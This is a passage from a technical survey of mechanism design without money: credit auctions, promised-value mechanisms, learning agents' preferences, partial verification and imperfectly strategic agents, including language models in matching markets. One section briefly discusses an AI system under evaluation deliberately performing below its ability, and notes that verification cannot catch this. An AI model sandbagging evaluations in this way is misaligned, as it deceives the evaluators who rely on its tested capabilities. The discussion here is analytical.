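The grid probably caused little error in these averages. The naive value should not depend on the penalty, and in the computations it varied by only 0.07 points on average. The proven bound on the error is too loose to be useful here, because with a penalty of 0.1 it allows an error of at least 33 points.

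### Credits in place of money

If the same agents return many times, the principal can reduce how much an agent can claim later if it claims a lot today. One way is to give agents an *artificial currency*, credits that they can spend only on the resource the principal is allocating. Feeding America, a network of US food banks, uses auctions with such a currency.

*Online Resource Sharing* (2025) describes a simple version. With n agents of equal importance and T rounds, each agent starts with T/n credits. In every round, each agent can bid up to its remaining credits, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays its bid. An agent that bids high every time soon runs out of credits and can't win later rounds that matter more to it.

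The principal in these models usually wants to give each item to the agent that values it most. *Competitive repeated allocation without payments* (Guo, Conitzer and Reeves, 2009) uses artificial payments to do this. With two agents, its method achieves at least 85% of the total value possible with real money, or 94% if each agent's value is simply high or low. With three or more agents, it guarantees 75%. These results require suitable discount factors.

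*Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) replaces fixed credits with promises of future value. The principal gives the item to the agent with the highest weighted report, and the weights depend on what the principal has promised each agent. Reporting a higher value improves an agent's chance of getting the item now but lowers its promised value, which reduces its weight in later rounds. The principal chooses the promises so that honesty is each agent's best strategy when the others are honest.

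With two agents, using promises gives a loss relative to the ideal allocation of order 1 − β, where β is the discount factor, and no mechanism can improve on this order. Quotas, which limit how often agents may make each claim, give a loss of order √(1 − β) at best. If β rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the loss therefore shrinks about a hundredfold with promises but only about tenfold with quotas.

*Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) extends the faster rate to any number of agents when values vary smoothly. The principal can then reward or penalise an agent with little loss of total value in rounds where two agents value the item almost equally. When values can take only a few levels and ties are uncommon, she can typically achieve only the slower rate.

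These results assume that each agent's values are independent from one round to the next. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studies an agent whose value tends to persist. Under the best mechanism, efficiency falls over time, and the agent may end up permanently deprived of the resource or permanently favoured.

*From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) shows how to turn any one-time mechanism with real payments into a repeated one with credits. Both the performance loss and the agents' possible gain from lying approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. According to Blanchard and Jaillet, when values come in discrete levels, the performance loss is of order 1/T, but agents may still gain up to about √(log T / T) by lying. If honesty must be exactly optimal, the loss is generally of order 1/√T.

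### What an agent can secure for itself

Other results guarantee each agent a minimum utility whatever the others do, even if they collude against it. This minimum is relative to the agent's *ideal utility*, the utility it would get from its favourite 1/n of the rounds.

The agents cannot all receive their ideal. Suppose two laboratories share a telescope for 100 nights, and each has a valuable use for it on half the nights, independently of the other. Each laboratory's ideal is 50 valuable nights, but on about 25 nights neither has a use for the telescope. That leaves about 75 nights, or about 37.5 each, which is 75% of the ideal. With many agents, the corresponding figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

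Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019) proved in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* that an agent in a credit auction can secure about half of its ideal utility over a long horizon. *Online Resource Sharing* raised this share to 59% by having the agent randomise its bids.

In *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025) reached 62.5% with a simpler scheme. Agents only say whether they want the item, and the principal chooses at random among those who do. If k agents ask, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k + 1) credits, which is 1.33 credits if it asked alone and 1.78 if two agents asked. An agent secures the guarantee by asking only when its value for the item is in its top 1/n.

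Some conflict between fairness and honesty remains even with credits. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies rules under which agents who lend resources early get priority in getting them back later. Such a rule can be efficient, or it can give agents no reason to misreport, but it cannot do both if it treats all agents alike.

Agents can secure more if their requests can wait. Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, consider laboratories that share a computing cluster and whose unserved jobs may expire. Their mechanism estimates how much each laboratory's reports reduce the service that every other laboratory can expect. If the total harm a laboratory does to any one of the others passes a limit, it must temporarily report that it has no jobs. A laboratory that reports its high-value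 jobs honestly rarely reaches the limit. Over a long horizon, it gets nearly the largest share of its ideal utility that a fully informed principal could guarantee to every laboratory. This share approaches 100% as jobs become less likely to expire.

The principal does not need to know how much the jobs are worth to each laboratory, and the average computation per period does not grow with the horizon. This is consistent with the hardness result for long horizons, which concerns finding the best plan for a principal with aims of her own. The mechanism only has to guarantee each laboratory a share of a benchmark.

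## Unknown preferences, checkable reports and imperfect liars

A principal with aims of her own usually needs to know what the agent wants, because her rewards and penalties have to outweigh its gain from lying. The cluster mechanism doesn't require this knowledge. In the basic model, the principal knows the agent's preferences, the agent can claim any state as easily as the true one, and it always tells the most profitable lie. Any of these assumptions can fail, and some of the failures help the principal.

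### The cost of misjudging the agent

In the one-period running example with a third action, the principal takes a₁ with probability ¾ and a₃ with probability ¼ after a report of s₁. This earns her 0.875 if the agent values a₃ at −3 in s₂. If the true value is −2, an agent in s₂ gets ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0.25 by reporting s₁, so it always reports s₁, and she earns only ½ × ¾ = 0.375. Even the truthful-report plan would have earned her 0.5, and ignoring the reports 0.8.

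If she knows only that the value is −2 or lower, she can raise the probability of a₃ to ⅓. The agent then has no reason to lie, and she earns 0.833. If the value could be as high as −1.5, she would have to raise the probability to ⅖, and she would earn no more than by ignoring the reports.

Deferred rewards sometimes make such a margin impossible. In the two-period version of the example, the principal earned 1.0 only because a₁ now and a₁ later were worth exactly the same to the agent in both states. If the agent discounts the second period by even 1%, it always reports s₁, and the principal earns 0.5.

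### Learning preferences from reports

The principal in *Learning to Lead* initially knows neither party's reward function nor how likely each state is. In each round, she announces a rule for responding to reports. The agent observes a new state, sends a report and then takes an action of its own. She sees only the reports, the outcomes and her own rewards, whereas the agent knows everything, including her algorithm. A patient agent could therefore lie now to mislead her about its preferences.

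To prevent this, she waits before using what she has learned. In the meantime, she either repeats the same rule or chooses actions at random. Suppose the agent values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, all rewards lie between −B and B, and she waits d rounds. Then the agent will give up at most

2Bγᵈ / (1 − γ)

in the current round for the sake of misleading her. With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.10 after a delay of 50 rounds and 0.0005 after 100. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 1,000 rounds to bring the limit below 0.01. If the agent doesn't discount the future at all, waiting achieves nothing.

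Once the agent is nearly myopic, its reports reveal its preferences. Only relative preferences matter for honesty, because adding a constant to the agent's values or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the incentive constraints unchanged. With three actions, relative preferences reduce to a direction, which the principal can treat as a point on a circle. She offers the agent lotteries over the actions, each favouring a different direction, and the agent picks the one closest to its own direction. She then halves the arc that contains the point and tests again. Twenty halvings narrow a full circle to about 0.0003 degrees.

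With several states there are several points, so she repeats each test until every state has probably occurred. She never learns which point belongs to which state, but she doesn't need to, because a report is used only to pick a lottery. With more than three actions, she estimates one coordinate at a time and then works out which coordinates belong together. All this requires the agent's preferences to differ between states, which they do in the version of the running example with a₃ but not in the original.

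In the remaining rounds, the principal considers only rules that make honesty strictly best for the agent under every set of preferences consistent with her estimates. This is the same precaution as raising the probability of a₃. Among these rules, she is optimistic about her own rewards and chooses the one that could have the highest value given the data so far. She therefore keeps trying promising rules until she learns that they are worse than she assumed.

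*Learning to Lead* measures her performance by *regret*, her total shortfall from what she could earn from a myopic agent if she knew everything. Her expected regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √T · (log T)³, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows.

This guarantee is useful only in very long relationships. Even if the constant were 1 and she could lose at most 1 per round, the bound would exceed her maximum possible loss for about the first 24 million rounds. The constant also grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

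The states are also independent from one round to the next, and the principal's actions don't affect them. The result therefore doesn't cover a research group for which one bad year makes another more likely. Regret is measured against a benchmark with a myopic agent, so it leaves out anything the principal could gain from deferred rewards.

### Unknown dynamics

In the learning problem of *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, neither the principal nor the agent knows the transition probabilities. They repeat the same multi-period problem for T episodes, and both learn the true state after each period. The principal first explores to estimate the probabilities, then computes a plan from her estimates and uses it in all remaining episodes.

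Regret over T episodes grows as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Exploring for N episodes adds about N to the regret and leaves an error of order 1/√N in each later episode, so the total is about N + T/√N. This is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order. An earlier lower bound for a sequential persuasion problem has the same rate, so the rate cannot be improved in general.

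In *Learning to Lead* the principal tightens the incentive constraints, but here she loosens them, because her estimates are never exact and a tiny error can make the best plan appear to violate a constraint. She accepts plans under which the agent could gain slightly by lying, and assumes that it won't lie for so little. The method also relies on the agent being truthful while she explores. The paper's defence is that the agent doesn't know the dynamics either, so it can't calculate its best lie. The most it could gain by lying also approaches zero per episode.

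Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies √T by about 32 and T^(2/3) by 100. The two methods solve different problems, so slower growth doesn't make the first one better. One works with a strategic agent but has no persistent state, while the other has a persistent state but needs a cooperative agent. Neither covers the company that has to learn what its research group wants while the group's current situation depends on its past.

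### When the agent has the wrong model

The agent may also be the one who is wrong about how the world works. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study a principal who knows the true transition probabilities and pays an agent that believes in different ones. The principal sees both the state and the agent's actions, so the agent has no reports to falsify.

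An invented example shows how she can profit when the agent is too optimistic. A task costs the agent 0.3 in effort and succeeds with probability 0.3, but the agent believes the probability is 0.6. If the agent knew the truth, she would have to offer 1 for success and would pay 0.3 on average. Given what the agent believes, an offer of 0.5 is enough, and she pays only 0.15 on average. The agent expects to break even but loses 0.15 on average.

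Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 random trials with five states, three actions and three periods. The principal promised higher payments than when both parties had the same model, but she actually paid less and earned more.

When the principal didn't know the agent's model, she tried to infer it from the agent's choices over 200 episodes, starting from about 300 candidates. With three periods per episode, she identified the right model. With one period, she sometimes settled on a wrong one because the agent rarely visited some states. When the candidates didn't include the agent's true model, her estimates did not converge. Yılmaz and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

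The same kind of mismatch can undermine a plan that relies on reports if the principal doesn't know about the agent's false belief, although a principal who does know can benefit from it. Suppose the agent in the two-period running example wrongly believes there is a 1% chance that the second period will never happen. It then behaves as though it discounted that period by 1%, and the principal's value falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

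### Learned mechanisms for several agents

With several agents, each one's best report may depend on what the others report. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* avoids this difficulty by searching only among mechanisms in which honesty is always best. The agents report their reward functions once, at the start, and the mechanism then controls an MDP whose state it can observe. It chooses the policy that maximises the expected total of

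Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(s, a) + b(s, a),

where rᵢ is agent i's reported reward. The designer sets the weights wᵢ and the *boosts* b, which favour particular actions in particular states.

Each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the rest of the sum, divided by its weight. Its reward minus its payment then equals the whole sum minus an amount it cannot influence, all divided by its weight. It therefore wants the mechanism to maximise the sum with its true rewards, which it achieves by reporting them honestly. This holds for any weights and boosts, so the designer can adjust both to suit her own objective.

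The experiments compared the tuned mechanisms with the standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which has equal weights and no boosts. In one set of experiments, a seller offered identical items one after another to bidders who each wanted one item and valued it at a random amount between 0 and 1.

| Bidders | Items | VCG revenue | Best tuned revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
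| 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

With two bidders and two items, neither bidder keeps the other from getting an item, so VCG charges them nothing. The tuned mechanism sometimes withholds an item, which works like a minimum price. Its revenue is close to the 0.5 (2 × ½ × ½) that the seller would earn by charging each bidder a fixed price of ½. When bidders already compete for scarce items, tuning adds little revenue. In another set of experiments, where the aim was to finish a series of tasks early, tuning reduced the finishing time by 2 to 17%.

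*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) uses no payments. Its mechanism is a neural network that receives one report from each agent and recommends a policy to each. The agents then act on their own, so an agent can misreport and also ignore the recommendation. Training penalizes the network for anything an agent could gain in this way or by refusing to take part.

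They tested it on two repeated two-player games, a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, and two congestion games with ten travellers. Agents generally had less to gain from misreporting than under ordinary multi-agent learning methods, where the gain was several times larger in the game of Chicken. The new mechanism achieved somewhat lower total welfare in the repeated games, but sometimes higher welfare in the traffic games.

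Here honesty is only approximately the best strategy, and the size of the remaining gain from lying is not fixed in advance. In the larger games, Guresti and colleagues estimated this gain by training an agent to deviate from honesty, so a more skilful liar might gain more. The affine mechanisms leave no gain from lying, but they need payments and an exactly optimal policy. Agents report only once in both approaches, so neither addresses an agent that learns something new each year and must decide each time whether to reveal it.

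### When lies are costly or impossible

Lying can take effort, as when a research group has to fake a demonstration to exaggerate its progress. In the running example, suppose a false report of s₁ lowers the agent's payoff by k. Under the truthful-report plan, an agent in s₂ still gains 1 − k by lying, so it lies whenever k is below 1, and the principal earns 0.5. If she plans for the agent's incentives, she can take a₁ with probability k after a report of s₁. The agent then gains nothing by lying, and she earns 0.8 + 0.2k, or 0.9 when k = 0.5. Any positive k therefore helps her, but a principal who trusts the reports benefits only once k reaches 1.

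If the agent cannot make the false claim, even the truthful-report plan earns the full 1.0. Economists call such restrictions *partial verification*. They help only if they rule out a lie that the agent wants to tell. Preventing false reports of s₂ would not help the principal here, because the agent never wants to make them.

Partial verification can also make the revelation principle fail. Suppose a group's progress is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and the group can exaggerate by one level without being caught but not by two. The group always wants to expand. The company earns 1 if it expands a group with medium or high progress or doesn't expand one with low progress, and 0 otherwise.

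An honest plan that expands medium groups must also expand low ones, because a low group can claim to be medium. The best such plan expands every group and earns ⅔. The company could instead earn 1 by expanding only groups that report high progress. This plan relies on medium groups falsely reporting high progress to get expanded, which low groups cannot do.

The usual proof fails because the new plan builds in the agent's exaggeration. When a group reports medium progress, the plan treats it as though it had reported high progress. A group with low progress can now report medium and be treated as high, even though it could not have reported high itself.

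The revelation principle can also fail when lies are possible but costly. If the principal can charge the agent for the lies that the plan tells on its behalf, the principle still holds as long as one large exaggeration never costs more than two smaller ones that add up to it. In 2016, Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer gave general conditions under which the principle holds with reporting costs. When these conditions fail, a linear program that considers only plans under which the agent does best by reporting honestly can miss the best plan.

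### Agents that can hide but not fake

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* considers agents that can hide a capability but can't fake one. For instance, an AI system under evaluation may deliberately perform below its ability, but it can't pass a test that is beyond it. The paper rules out gaps like the one in the three-level example. If one type of agent can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, then the first can also imitate the third. The revelation principle then holds over many periods, even if the agent also takes hidden actions after reporting.

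One-sided verification also changes the payoff the principal must give the agent for honesty. Normally, a skilled agent's payoff must be high enough that it doesn't pose as a less skilled one, but low enough that a less skilled agent doesn't pose as it. For neighbouring levels of skill, these two limits meet and fix how fast the payoff rises with skill. If nobody can fake skill, only the lower limit remains, so the payoff can rise faster. The paper calls the excess over this minimum rate the "verification wedge". Any additional payoff that results is a *verification rent*, on top of the usual reward for private information.

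Verification therefore helps most against agents that want to look better than they are. It does not help against a skilled agent that gains by appearing unskilled, which is the case that worries people who evaluate AI systems.

When several agents have related information, the principal can also compare their reports. If agents choose from a fixed list of reports and each true state implies clearly different predictions about what the other agents know, large enough penalties for poor predictions make every lie unprofitable. Penalties work less well when agents can shade their reports by any amount. If exaggerating by x gains an agent x and the expected penalty is 50x², the agent exaggerates by 0.01. Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration, but no finite penalty of this form removes it.

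### Agents that do not choose the best lie

Some agents may report honestly even when lying would benefit them. If a share h of agents in the running example always tell the truth and the rest lie whenever it helps them, the truthful-report plan earns 0.5 + 0.5h. This exceeds the 0.8 from ignoring the reports only if h is above 60%. Mixing the two plans, by taking a₁ with some probability after a report of s₁, earns an amount in between, so one of the two plans is always at least as good.

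In laboratory experiments on matching markets, where a mechanism assigns people to schools or jobs based on the rankings they submit, people sometimes lie when it can't help them and tell the truth when lying could. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants misreported their rankings even though honesty could never hurt them. Some may not have recognised this, while others may have distrusted the mechanism or found its rules too complicated. Participants have also reported honestly at high rates under a mechanism called Efficiency-Adjusted Deferred Acceptance (EADA), although it can sometimes reward lying.

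Hoshino and colleagues then let language models take part in such markets, describing the same rules as a labour market, high-school admissions or nursery places. The models reported truthfully substantially more often than people had in comparable experiments with EADA and the older Deferred Acceptance mechanism. But they were not always more truthful under Top Trading Cycles than under EADA, even though lying under Top Trading Cycles never helps and can lead to a worse match. Some of their false reports therefore cannot have been good strategy.

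Mistakes of this kind can hurt a principal who relies on incentives. In the running example with a₃, the incentive-aware plan earns 0.875 if the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent sends the wrong report with probability e in either state, the plan earns 0.875 − 0.575e, because a mistake lowers the expected value from 0.75 to 0.6 in s₁ and from 1 to 0 in s₂. The principal does better by ignoring the reports if the agent makes mistakes more than about 13% of the time.

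Scruples, disutility from lying and claims that the agent cannot fake all reduce the loss from strategic reporting. The loss can increase if the agent is confused or the principal misjudges its preferences, and the damage can be greatest under the plans that were expected to earn the principal the most. In this example, the plan that ignores the reports earns 0.8 regardless of the agent's preferences, beliefs or mistakes.
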